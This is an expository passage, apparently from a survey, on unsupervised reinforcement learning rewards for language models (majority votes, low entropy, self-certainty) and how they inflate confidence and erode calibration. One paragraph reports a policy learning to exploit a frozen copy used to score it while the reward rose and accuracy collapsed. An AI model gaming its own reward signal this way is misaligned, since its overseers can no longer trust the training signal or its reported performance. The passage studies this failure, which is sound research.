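Some methods use no outside evaluator. With a majority-vote reward, the policy answers a question many times, and each response that matches the most common answer earns 1 point. Other methods reward low entropy, meaning probability concentrated on few continuations, or high self-certainty, a measure of how far the policy's predictions are from uniform. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) shows that most of these rewards fit one mathematical framework and sharpen the distribution the policy already has.

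Sharpening can raise accuracy without adding any knowledge. Take again the calibrated policy that gives its leading answer 60% probability on each of 100 questions and is right on 60, and suppose that its only other answer is right on the remaining 40. A randomly sampled response is right with probability

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52.$$

If training makes the policy always give its leading answer, accuracy rises to 60% but confidence rises to 100%. On the 40 questions where that answer is wrong, the policy gave the right answer in two out of five attempts before training and never gives it afterwards.

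The example shows that confidence and accuracy can both rise while calibration gets much worse, which complicates the most encouraging results. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded low entropy and found that confidence and accuracy rose together in two Qwen models on mathematics problems. Random rewards did much less well, so the policy's confidence must have contained useful information. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says entropy rewards work only if the model already assigns fairly high probability to good solutions and its confidence is related to correctness. The survey also warns that such training may eventually produce overconfidence and worse reasoning.

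Majority votes can supply surprisingly accurate rewards at first. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. If the majority answer is wrong but few responses agree with it, most of the other responses are also wrong and correctly earn nothing. Let $a$ be the share of questions with a right majority answer, and $s$ the average share of responses behind a wrong one. Ignoring right answers that lose the vote, the share of correct rewards is

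$$1-(1-a)\,s.$$

With $a=0.37$, the majority answer is right for 37% of prompts. If 92% of rewards are right, wrong majority answers must account for only about 13% of the responses to their prompts. This share, $s$, grows as training makes the policy more consistent, so if $a$ stays the same, the policy's growing confidence makes its own evaluator less accurate. If every response matched its majority answer, only 37% of the rewards would be right.

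Longer training runs show this decline. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the policy's responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. Measuring self-certainty with a frozen copy of the policy did not solve the problem, because the policy learned to exploit the copy by about step 100.

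In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. They estimated answer probability by the share of responses that gave the most common answer. This share rose much faster with majority votes and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy in that run levelled off around step 125 and ended at 22.1%, up from 7.5% before training. If nearly all the policy's responses to each question agreed by then, it was overconfident by almost 80 points. Training with the true answers raised accuracy to 62.7%.

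As a remedy, Yang and colleagues gave less weight to questions on which the policy produced very few different answers. They also used confidence scores from earlier steps to improve the votes. Together these changes raised accuracy only to 23.5%.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace a verifier, and whether the errors across a batch of questions have a common component. Errors that pull the policy's weights in unrelated directions partly cancel when training averages over the batch, but a common component accumulates. The pull towards agreement seems to be such a component, because it is present on every question whether the majority is right or wrong. Overconfidence could therefore build up even if the errors about particular answers cancel.

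A small amount of outside checking helps far more than adjusting the votes. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify majority answers before rewarding them. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. In another experiment, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose at random. Lin and colleagues also found that testing their evaluator's highest-rated proposals worked better than testing a random selection.
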